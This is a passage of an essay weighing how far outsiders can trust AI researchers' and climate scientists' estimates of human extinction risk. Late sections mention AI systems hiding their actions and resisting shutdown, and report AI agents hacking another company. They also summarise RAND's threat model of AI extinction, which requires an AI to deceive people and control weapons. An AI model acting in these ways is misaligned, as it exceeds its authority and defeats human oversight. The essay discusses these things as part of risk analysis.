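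"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, gives four reasons for concern. Changes in climate contributed to the fall of earlier societies and to each of the five mass extinctions. Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. Many smaller stresses, such as crop failures and lost land, could combine until institutions fail together across the world. A hotter planet could also make it harder for survivors to recover from another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. The paper projects that about 2 billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070 if emissions are fairly high and population growth is high. About 30 million people live in such places today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

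Kemp and colleagues explain why they are reluctant to give a probability of extinction. They write that emissions, warming and damage are all uncertain, so "we can't objectively prescribe probabilities to different outcomes". They describe climate damage as deeply uncertain, meaning that people don't know the probabilities, the chain of causes or even the full range of outcomes. They say the closest things to a direct study of how climate change could cause extinction or global catastrophe are popular science books. One of these, *Our Final Warning*, concludes that 6 °C of warming would endanger the survival of the human species.

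Their definition of an "extinction threat" raises a further obstacle. It covers any plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk, so climate change could qualify without being the final cause. Suppose drought helps start a war between nuclear powers, and the survivors later die in an epidemic. Two scientists with identical forecasts could give very different numbers for climate change because one attributes that extinction to climate change and the other to war or disease. A survey would have to specify how to attribute such cases.

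Kemp was less reserved in conversation, calling extinction over the next century "highly unlikely" because humans are "incredibly resilient", according to The Columbian. His reason is a judgement about people rather than the atmosphere. Jonathan Overpeck of the University of Michigan, who had no part in the article, told the same reporter that the stakes may be higher than scientists had thought, but he gave no number either.

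Critics of the article mostly disputed its emphasis. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios and that society should prioritize avoiding them. But they argue that the IPCC and the wider public debate already give these scenarios too much space. Their main example is RCP8.5, the highest emission pathway that the IPCC uses. Kemp and colleagues had written that this pathway most closely matched total emissions so far, but conceded that cheaper renewable energy and new policies may change that. The disagreement is therefore largely about the first factor in the formula above, the probability of a scenario, which the IPCC leaves open.

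Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that catastrophic climate risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". After other critics raised political questions, Kemp and colleagues denied in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022) that research on extreme risks is in tension with democratic climate action. People can argue for a long time about whether a risk is plausible, neglected or safe to study without having to say whether its probability is 1 percent or 1 in a million.

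Some climate scientists firmly reject talk of extinction. Michael Mann, a climatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for years against what he calls doomism, at greatest length in his book *The New Climate War* (2021). In his view, the science does not support claims that warming is about to run out of control and wipe out humanity, and such claims discourage people from acting. He is disputing the belief that extinction is likely or unavoidable, so someone could agree with him completely and still put the chance at 0.01 percent or at 1 percent.

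### A 5 percent that is not about extinction

One figure from climate scientists resembles the AI median, but it is the probability of a level of warming, not of extinction. In *Well below 2 °C* (2017), Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan paired a central estimate of warming with a "low-probability" estimate that has a 5 percent chance. They classed warming of more than 1.5 °C as dangerous, more than 3 °C as catastrophic, and more than 5 °C as "unknown", which they said implied something beyond catastrophe, including existential threats. They found that if emissions continue unchecked, the low-probability warming reaches the catastrophic level by 2050.

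The 5 percent is the chance of warming at the high end of the range projected for given emissions, but some press accounts reported it as the chance that climate change will wipe out humanity. It is a value for only the middle factor in the formula, and treating it as the chance of extinction sets the other two factors to 100 percent. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that emissions go unchecked, a 5 percent chance that warming then exceeds 5 °C, and a 1 percent chance that such warming kills everyone. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 10,000. The 20 percent and the 1 percent are illustrative and do not come from Xu and Ramanathan.

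### Where the extinction figures come from

The numerical estimates in circulation for the risk of human extinction from climate change come from people who compare threats to humanity for a living. The philosopher Toby Ord gave one in *The Precipice* (2020), 80,000 Hours gives two in its profile of climate change, and John Halstead gave others in a book-length 2022 report written as research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

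| Who | Event | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 | Personal judgement after a review of the science |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction caused directly | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | A guess, after working through the worst plausible warming |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction through other hazards that climate change makes worse | About 1 in 10,000 | A guess, scaled up from the direct figure |
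| Halstead | Extinction caused directly, over all time | No more than about 1 in 100,000 | Several simple models |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe caused indirectly | About 1 in 100,000 | A model of war between great powers, plus judgement |

The figures in the table refer to different events. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. That includes both extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so his figure is an upper limit on his probability of extinction alone. The ESPAI question includes permanent disempowerment, so Ord's figure is closer to it than the others are. Ord presented his number as a rough order of magnitude. He argued that the only known ways for climate change to end humanity directly are extreme greenhouse effects that would evaporate the oceans, but he allowed for mechanisms that nobody has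 thought of yet.

To assess the risk of direct extinction, 80,000 Hours works out a worst case for warming. It starts from the highest estimate it could find of the fossil fuels people could ever extract, 2,860 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning roughly that much would raise carbon dioxide to about 2,000 parts per million, from 278 before industrialization, and would bring a 1-in-6 chance of more than 9 °C of warming by 2100. In a disputed model, clouds over the oceans could then break up and add another 8 °C. From this, 80,000 Hours puts the worst case on a short timescale at about 13 °C.

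80,000 Hours then considers whether anyone would survive. At 13 °C of warming, people in the tropics could not work outdoors for most of the year, and one expert it consulted guessed that hundreds of millions would die. But much land would stay cool enough to live on. Even if all the polar ice melted and the seas rose by 80 metres, most land would remain above water, and farming would continue in many regions. If 13 °C is close to the maximum, this is a strong argument that the risk of extinction is very small, but a much weaker argument for any particular number. 80,000 Hours calls its figure of 1 in 1,000,000 a guess.

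80,000 Hours has weaker support for its estimate of the indirect risk. It supposes that climate change adds at most a few orders of magnitude more risk through other hazards than it poses directly, and settles on 1 in 10,000. But the indirect risk depends little on the direct one. How much heat and drought raise the chance of nuclear war depends on politics in places such as Kashmir, and would be the same whether the direct risk were one in a million or one in a billion. An earlier version of the profile put the direct risk at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000, so the estimates have since fallen by factors of 100 and 10 respectively.

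Halstead is more explicit about his models and their limits. He reasons that the Earth has been as much as 17 °C hotter than today without a runaway process that ended all life, and that burning all recoverable fossil fuels could not raise carbon dioxide enough to start one. To estimate the indirect risk, he models how climate change might contribute to war between great powers. His best guess is 1 in 100,000, and he finds it hard to get the result above 1 in 1,000. He warns that such models can create false precision, since there is almost no research on many of their inputs.

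These three opinions are not independent. 80,000 Hours recommends both Ord's book and Halstead's report, and it thanks Halstead for his comments on the profile. It also thanks Goodwin Gibbins, who co-wrote *Climate Endgame* with ten others, so climate researchers had some influence on the text. But none of the figures comes from a panel of climate scientists. The AI researchers' 5 percent is fifty times Ord's 1 in 1,000, but comparing the two means deferring to AI researchers about AI and to a philosopher about the climate. Anyone willing to defer to Ord on both would do better to use his figure for AI, which is 1 in 10.

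### What follows from the silence

An outsider could infer from the lack of numbers that climate scientists think the risk is negligible, since people seldom publish probabilities for things they consider absurd. Verbal judgements, such as the MIT Climate Portal's "Almost certainly not", support this reading. If this reading is right, premise 2 holds, and AI ranks higher unless the AI researchers' figure is far too high.

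Scientists may instead believe that no number is justified. Kemp and colleagues say nearly the same, and authors working under the IPCC's rules learn to withhold numbers when they do not understand the causes of an outcome. A scientist who believes this might be quite worried, so an outsider who defers to her cannot assume the probability is close to zero.

The most mundane explanation is that nobody has asked climate scientists for a number. If so, the lack of estimates comes from survey designers' choices and isn't evidence of what climate scientists think. All three explanations may be true of different scientists, or even of the same one. A scientist could think extinction very unlikely, distrust any figure for it, and never have been surveyed about it.

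Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should change a probability, shows how much the choice of explanation matters. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20 percent probability that a given climate scientist privately thinks the extinction risk is high. The scientist has published no figure. If half of the worried scientists would stay silent, and 90 percent of the others would, then:

P(worried, given silence) = (0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.10 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 12%

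The silence has cut the probability from 20 to 12 percent, because worried scientists speak up more often than others and this one did not. Now suppose that professional norms (a later section discusses the pressure towards caution) keep nearly everyone quiet, so that 90 percent of worried scientists and 95 percent of the others stay silent:

P(worried, given silence) = (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 19%

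Here the outsider learns almost nothing from the silence. Among 1,000 silent scientists, she would expect about 190 to be privately worried, compared with 200 if she had ignored the silence and 122 under the first set of assumptions. If nobody asks for a figure and nobody volunteers one, the worried and unworried scientists are all silent, and the probability that any one of them is worried stays at exactly 20 percent.

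All these inputs are invented, including the starting 20 percent, but there is some evidence about which case is closer to reality. If worried scientists published high probabilities of extinction, the most likely to do so would be those who write articles about climate change and human extinction. Kemp and his colleagues wrote one in a leading journal and still gave no probability. This suggests that even worried scientists rarely give figures, which makes the second calculation more realistic than the first. The scientists' statements are better evidence than their silence, since Kemp could have told a reporter that extinction was quite likely but said the opposite.

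## What makes someone an expert on an event that has never happened

Under the argument from expert opinion, outsiders should defer to AI researchers about AI and to climate scientists about the climate. But neither group has observed a human extinction, so any expertise they have on it must come from something other than experience.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and has the skills to answer new questions with them. This standard is partly absolute, so if nearly everyone is badly wrong about a subject, someone slightly less wrong still isn't an expert. On this definition there may be no experts on human extinction, even though some people have studied it far more than others.

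### How an outsider can recognise an expert

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree when she cannot judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she can use. Later sections cover one of them, the experts' interests and biases. The table applies the other four to extinction.

| Evidence | AI researchers | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the experts give | The surveys mostly collect numbers without reasons | *Climate Endgame* gives reasons without a number |
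| Agreement among experts | Answers run from near 0 to 100 percent | Few have commented, and those who do usually call extinction very unlikely |
| Credentials and other experts' appraisals | Papers at leading AI venues | Papers in leading journals, IPCC authorship |
| Past record | None on extinction | None on extinction |

Credentials help least in identifying experts on extinction risk, because they certify skill in machine learning or climate physics, and nobody awards them for judging whether humans would survive a disaster.

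Goldman shows that the number of experts who agree can mislead an outsider if they did not reach their views independently. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is serious, and that each expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is serious as if it is not. One warning should raise her estimate to about 18 percent, and ten warnings from independent experts should raise it to about 99 percent. If nine of the ten would repeat whatever the tenth believes, true or false, all ten warnings together should raise it only to about 18 percent.

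Real experts are usually partly independent of one another, and Goldman requires no more than that for extra opinions to count. An expert who listens to a colleague's reasons, looks for objections and then agrees adds some evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions does not always hold. The principle might fail when a follower has chosen carefully whom to follow, because that choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

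Since only about a tenth of ESPAI respondents had taken a particular interest in the subject, many of the others may have taken their estimates from the same few prominent researchers. If so, the thousands of answers reflect far fewer independent judgements. The same could be true of climate scientists who call extinction very unlikely.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence of who is an expert. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. Ordinary people can't assess it now, but on that day anyone in the city can look up and check. An expert who is repeatedly right about such predictions has shown that she knows something.

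Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by waiting for the outcome. If extinction happens, no one is left to check the forecast, and if it doesn't, an outsider learns very little about which forecaster to trust. Suppose she is undecided between a forecaster who gives extinction this century a 5 percent chance and one who gives it 0.1 percent. If humanity is still here in 2100, her confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50 percent to about 49 percent.

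### Judgement without feedback

Experts often make good judgements that they can't fully explain. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuitions, although they came from rival traditions, one that studies experts' errors and one that studies their successes. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and prompt, clear feedback.

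Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because they have watched many sick infants and soon learned which ones got worse. Long-range political forecasters fail the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of them, in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

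Neither AI researchers nor climate scientists have had any feedback on predictions of extinction. Part of the question also resembles the political forecasts in Tetlock's study, since the outcome would depend on what governments and companies do over decades. If an AI researcher's 5 percent estimate or a climate scientist's "almost certainly not" is an intuition, Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no reason to trust it.

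They also warn that expertise is usually patchy. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman thinks this patchiness makes professionals overconfident, because success at one task encourages them to trust themselves at another. An AI researcher learns within days or weeks whether a training run has worked. That could make her feel surer than she should about what AI will do to humanity.

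Klein had noticed that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer the consequences of their errors, tend to resist giving opinions outside their competence. The same habit may help explain why climate scientists are reluctant to estimate the probability of extinction, and why Dietterich declined to take the AI survey.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and a tested theory can sometimes substitute for feedback. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Climate science has a tested theory of how emissions cause warming, which is only part of the path to extinction. AI research has no comparable theory of when people would lose control of an advanced system.

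### Questions that belong to several fields

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is needed to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is needed to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Harry Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who search for gravitational waves.

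AI researchers have contributory expertise in building AI systems, and climate scientists have contributory expertise in explaining the climate. Most of them have neither contributory nor interactional expertise in epidemiology or nuclear strategy. Someone who compares threats to humanity, as Toby Ord does, may have interactional expertise in many fields, which would make him better able to combine what their specialists know. But he can't learn from specialists what none of them knows, such as how likely a global famine is to kill the last survivors.

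In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) discusses experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work as he claimed.

Ballantyne argues that trespassing is easiest to miss when a question needs evidence or skills from more than one field. He calls such questions hybridized. His example is the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Human extinction involves at least as wide a mix of fields, which the next section goes through. By this standard, a machine learning researcher who gives a confident probability of extinction and a climate physicist who confidently rules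 it out are both trespassing.

Nathan Ballantyne's "Epistemic Trespassing" considers three defences for an expert who passes judgment on questions in another field. She might say that the other field has no relevant evidence, that her own evidence already settles the matter, or that her skills carry over. The first defence has some force for AI. If a system far more capable than humans set out to kill everyone, it might not matter much how well farms or hospitals could cope with ordinary disasters. However, this assumes that such a system will exist and that nobody could stop it, and both points are in dispute. Climate scientists can't make the same argument, because warming doesn't adapt to people's efforts to survive it, so local food and shelter matter a great deal.

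For the third defence, Ballantyne discusses experiments on whether people can apply old knowledge to new tasks. In one, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters moved the target to a new depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. So skills can carry over when the same principle governs both tasks, but it is hard to name a principle of machine learning that also governs how isolated communities survive. Ballantyne also reports that transfer between fields often fails, and that people often believe their skills have transferred when they have not.

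Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that experts can justify trespassing on other fields more often than most philosophers allow, provided they know how and to whom to defer. ESPAI respondents have little opportunity to defer to anyone. According to AI Impacts, the survey takes about 15 minutes, so few respondents can have consulted an epidemiologist before answering.

Experts can also avoid trespassing on other fields by making conditional claims. An AI researcher stays within her field when she says that, if companies widely deployed a certain kind of system, people would be unable to correct it. Ballantyne treats such claims as part of an expert's own subject. They are probably the most reliable claims either field can make about extinction, but the main ESPAI question is about the chance of the final outcome.

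### Track records on temperature and on AI milestones

Knowing how a system works and forecasting what it will do are different skills. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions, mostly in psychology and medicine, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and the rest showed no difference. The professionals understood their patients, but this rarely made their predictions more accurate than a formula's.

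Climate modellers have a good forecasting record on temperature. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming observed afterwards. Ten matched closely. Some of the others were wrong mainly because emissions and other influences on the climate had not developed as the modellers assumed. After Hausfather and colleagues corrected for this, 14 of the 17 matched.

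The correction shows that the modellers understood how the atmosphere responds to greenhouse gases but were less successful at predicting how much people would emit. Estimating the risk of extinction requires both skills, as well as the ability to forecast how societies would cope, which Hausfather and colleagues did not test.

AI researchers have a weaker record, with errors in both directions. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. More recently, researchers have tended to underestimate progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They put the chance at about 9 percent, and in July 2025 two companies' systems reached that standard. One such miss could be chance,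 but the experts' forecasts for other AI tests in the same exercise were also too low.

In the 2022 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2024 round, that date moved up to 2042. Changes in who answered may explain part of the difference, but an 18-year shift between the two rounds suggests that progress surprised many respondents.

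Researchers who underestimate AI's progress could still overestimate its danger. The forecasts that failed were about capability, and a system can win a mathematics medal without being any harder to control. However, if powerful systems arrive sooner than expected, there is less time to learn how to control them, which is a reason to think these researchers might underestimate the danger too.

Temperature forecasts alone can't determine whether climate change will cause human extinction, but they supply one of the quantities needed to estimate that risk. Nobody has shown how to use an AI system's test scores to estimate the probability that humans will lose control of AI.

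### Builders and observers

AI researchers help to build the hazard they are asked about, whereas climate scientists study one that other people cause. The counterpart of an AI researcher might be an engineer who designs coal-fired power stations. Nobody would survey such engineers about whether climate change will end humanity, because they know how much coal a plant burns but have no special knowledge of how the carbon dioxide affects harvests on another continent.

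If this objection is right, an outsider looking for the AI equivalent of climate scientists should consult people who study AI's effects on the world, such as economists, security analysts and researchers who test systems for dangerous behaviour. Some of them publish at AI venues and will be among the ESPAI respondents, but the survey does not select for them.

The best reply is that AI developers know how controllable their systems are. A climate scientist can ignore how a power station works, because carbon dioxide behaves the same way whichever station emits it, but an AI system's behaviour depends on how people trained it. If the danger is that a system resists correction, the people who try to correct such systems every day have relevant experience. On this view, the closer comparison is with a nuclear engineer, who knows both how to run a reactor and how it might fail.

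The reply applies to only some of the people in the survey. A researcher who has published on image recognition may never have tried to control a system that plans and acts for itself. Those who have tried can report only on present systems, which may be much easier to control than the future systems in the survey question. The builders' knowledge therefore gives an outsider a reason to take their warnings about control seriously, but much less reason to accept their estimate of the probability of extinction, which also depends on what would happen after control was lost.

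### Two models of deference

The tests so far suggest that both groups have expertise on part of the question. How an outsider should use their opinions depends on what deference involves, which philosophers disagree about.

Linda Zagzebski argues that when an outsider recognises someone as an authority, the authority's belief should *replace* the outsider's own reasons on the matter, not merely add to them. A patient who trusts her cardiologist does not average the cardiologist's opinion with her own hunch. Jennifer Lackey argues that experts are better understood as advisers, whose opinions are often very strong evidence that an outsider should weigh with everything else she knows.

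The two models imply similar advice when experts agree, but different advice when expert answers run from near 0 to near 100 percent, as they do in the AI surveys. Under Zagzebski's model, the outsider should adopt the authority's belief, but these experts don't share one. If she chose a respondent from the 2024 round at random, she would have at least a one-in-four chance of adopting an estimate of 1 percent or lower, and the same chance of adopting one of 25 percent or higher. To choose more carefully, she would have to use her own judgement about AI, which she is supposed to set aside under this model.

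An outsider who treats the whole field as the authority and adopts its median would be adopting a statistic that most of the respondents don't believe. A defender of Zagzebski could say that a field this divided has no authority on the question, so the outsider may rely on her own reasons. That reply is consistent, but it means the strong model doesn't support the argument from expert opinion.

Lackey's model can accommodate the spread in expert estimates. An outsider might put the risk at 1 percent on her own and give the survey a third of the weight. She would then arrive at 4 percent using the 2024 median of 10 percent, or 6.8 percent using the mean of 18.3 percent. These weights are arbitrary, and the model does not determine what they should be. But it allows her to give the experts less weight when they disagree or answer outside their field, and to pay more attention to those who explain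 their reasoning.

The drawback is that the outsider has to rely partly on her own judgement. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes why philosophers since Goldman have been wary of this: experts are much better trained, so a novice who tries to settle the issue herself is likely to do worse. On extinction, though, experts have that advantage on only some of the steps, so relying on her own judgement is a less serious handicap than it would be in medicine.

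Under the strong model, she would simply adopt the view that extinction from climate change is very unlikely, because the scientists who comment mostly agree on it. If she treated them as advisers instead, she would reach much the same view but hold it less firmly, since few of them have been asked and they don't study human survival.

### Whether the estimates are fit for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give no weight to estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

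1. She can count how often similar events have happened, as an insurer does with car accidents. Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI.
2. She can calculate the probability from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. No such theory exists for technological progress or loss of control.
3. She can rely on her own judgement and point to her record. But no record can show that someone is good at estimating very small risks.

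They support the last claim with a thought experiment in which two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as ten thousand times larger than it is. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better using a standard scoring method, and about a trillion using a second common method. An expert could therefore have an excellent record and still exaggerate rare dangers enormously.

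Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on forecasts of extinction from AI, but they accept such forecasts as an academic exercise. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record. Their concern about policy is legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and that researchers' guess of a 5 percent risk does not explain it. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply aggregate researchers' numbers.

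In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace answers this kind of criticism with two reasons to collect the answers even if they are unreliable as forecasts. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People have often claimed that nobody in the field does, which would be reassuring if it were true. Second, she argues that governments have to guess anyway, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology is a bet on how much good or harm it will do. She would rather they use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials.

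Grace's first point holds even if every number in the survey is badly wrong, because it depends only on many insiders taking the danger seriously. Her second is less conclusive, because although governments do have to guess, it doesn't follow that AI researchers guess better than other people. Grace herself says the right response to the figures is often urgent and more careful analysis rather than action on the exact numbers.

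In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that such policies should also help if the risk is high. That seems right, because if the probability is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it can't show that they are unnecessary either.

The same objection would rule out most estimates of extinction from climate change, including Ord's 1 in 1,000 and the indirect estimates by 80,000 Hours and John Halstead. There are no past human extinctions to count, so nobody can have a track record of predicting them. Theory helps with direct extinction through heat, because physics limits how far the planet could warm, but it doesn't supply a specific estimate. For extinction through war or famine, theory is no more useful than it is for AI.

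According to another comment on the essay, climate estimates have one advantage over AI estimates. Researchers can describe a future in which nobody tries to limit warming, then compare policies with it. A future in which nobody tries to make AI controllable is much harder to imagine, because companies want products that do what customers ask.

If applied consistently, the objection rules out estimates of extinction risk from both climate change and AI, so it can't be used to show that climate change is the greater risk. But disregarding the estimates would weaken the case for halting the development of advanced AI much more than the case for cutting emissions. Governments can justify cutting emissions by the damage from heat, floods and lost harvests, while proposals to halt AI development often depend on the chance of extinction or something close to it.

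## Which fields know about each step towards extinction

Climate physicists and AI researchers each know part of how their hazard could kill everyone. To find out which part, one can split the path to extinction into steps and ask who studies each one. The probability of extinction along that path is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

### The two chains

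The climate chain has roughly five steps.

| Step | Disciplines that study it |
|---|---|
| People emit enough greenhouse gas for extreme warming | Economics, political science |
| The planet warms by that much | Climate physics |
| Heat, drought and floods ruin harvests, health and habitable land | Agronomy, medicine, ecology |
| States and trade fail across the world | Political science, economics, history |
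| Every survivor dies | No established discipline |

Climate physicists know the second step well. They also help with the third, because an agronomist needs a rainfall forecast to estimate a harvest. But physics doesn't cover whether a failed harvest brings down a government, which depends on prices, food reserves and how the government responds.

The AI chain has four steps.

| Step | Disciplines that study it |
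|---|---|
| Someone builds AI systems capable enough to threaten humanity | Machine learning |
| People lose control of the systems, or misuse them | Machine learning for loss of control, security studies for misuse |
| The systems or their users acquire the means to kill most people | Virology, chemistry, nuclear engineering, robotics |
| Every survivor dies | No established discipline |

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts worry about two broad paths, misuse and loss of control. Machine learning researchers know much more about loss of control than about misuse. They can test whether a system hides its actions or resists shutdown, and they sometimes see failures outside a test. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could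 kill us all?*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report still judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, Axios reports. Training neural networks gives little insight into how many people would use AI to start a deadly epidemic, which is a question about terrorists and governments.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an AI researcher gives a 0.2 chance that someone builds systems capable enough to threaten humanity, and a 0.5 chance that people then lose control of them. The product is 0.1. To get from there to extinction she needs the chance that loss of control ends in everyone's death, which combines the last two steps of the AI chain. She might put it at 0.5 or at 0.01:

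0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 percent

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

For climate change, suppose there is a 0.1 chance of extreme warming and a 0.1 chance that such warming causes a global collapse. The chance that a collapse kills every survivor might be 0.01 or 0.1:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Both AI calculations use the same knowledge of machine learning, but their results differ by a factor of fifty, so the step outside the researcher's field determines the order of magnitude. Disagreements within her field matter less, because a colleague who thought capable systems twice as likely would only double the result.

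The ranking of the two hazards also depends on the last step. With these numbers, the two could be equally likely to cause extinction, at 1 in 1,000 each, or AI could be up to 500 times as likely. Climate change ranks higher only if a collapse is more than ten times as likely to kill everyone as a loss of control is. This could be true, because people could lose control to AI systems without anyone dying, whereas a global collapse would already have killed a great many. But a hostile AI system, unlike warming, might seek out survivors.

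### From warming to collapse

In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021) tried to connect the middle steps on the path from climate change to extinction. They found that earlier writers had either avoided the subject as too speculative or speculated without evidence, and that nobody had described a clear and credible way for climate change to cause a global catastrophe. They recommend copying nuclear winter researchers, who showed that a nuclear winter was possible before working out how many explosions would cause one.

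Beard and colleagues argue that people can adapt to most environments, so a change threatens humanity only if it is too profound, too fast or too complex to adapt to, or if it works against people's attempts to adapt. They doubt that warming is profound or fast enough, so they look for the danger in complexity and feedback.

Their main example is a loop they call a "global systems death spiral". Warming damages ecosystems, and the loss of fertile soil and pollinating insects reduces harvests. Food shortages contribute to conflict and state failure. Governments in turmoil stop protecting forests and fisheries, which damages ecosystems further. Each time round, societies have fewer resources left to break the loop.

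The evidence for the links is uneven. They cite a projection that warming of about 4 °C would cut maize yields in Africa by 19 percent and bean yields by 68 percent. The evidence that hunger leads to war is weaker, since the studies they review suggest that climate affects small-scale violence more than wars between states. To their knowledge, nobody had rigorously assessed how climate change affects the risk of nuclear war. They cite a model with 14 ways for a nuclear exchange to begin and 60 past incidents that might have started one. Since none did, they infer that the world's political system is good at defusing crises, and they worry that warming could weaken this ability.

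The usual reply is that better farming has raised yields much faster than warming has reduced them. This answers forecasts of lower average harvests well, but it answers the fear that several large crops could fail in the same year less well. Agronomists and economists are better placed than climate physicists to judge which matters more.

Beard is a philosopher, and his co-authors include Luke Kemp, who trained in international relations, and Asaf Tzachor, who studies food systems. The group therefore knew more about the steps after warming than a panel of physicists would. But they gave no probability, and they traced the steps only as far as global catastrophe, which could leave more than 7 billion people alive.

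In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) cite an empirical study by the engineers Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood of one chain of climate disasters. But *The existential risk space of climate change* says that the point at which climate risks become existential is still poorly defined and analysed.

### RAND's study of the physical steps

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the physical steps of the AI chain in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, and left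 aside whether it would try. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet.

Nuclear weapons turned out to be the weakest of the three threats. The world has just over 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer writes that people are too dispersed for them to hit everyone directly. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The Debrief reports that the nuclear specialist Edward Geist has said much the same about existing arsenals, though he thinks a country could build one large enough to cause extinction if it really wanted to.

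RAND's researchers could not rule out extinction by pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. Several engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find and kill them too. By then the people who run power stations and data centres would be dead or in hiding. The researchers thought the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

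Deliberate heating came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks people could survive faster warming from carbon dioxide by moving, if necessary, to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The researchers accepted this as a true extinction threat, but could not say what AI would add to it. This part of the AI chain depends on climate physics.

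An AI system would need four things to succeed by any of these means, the team concluded.

1. It would need the goal of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions from the rest.
4. It would need to keep running without people to maintain it.

Machine learning researchers can study the goal and the deception, but the other two requirements depend much more on robotics, power supply and industrial engineering.

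Vermeer describes the team as a scientist (himself), an engineer and a mathematician, and says they had to put aside their scepticism about AI. He mentions no virologist or machine learning researcher. So the study is strongest on physical limits, such as how much farmland a given number of warheads could contaminate, and weaker on whether an AI system could acquire the four abilities.

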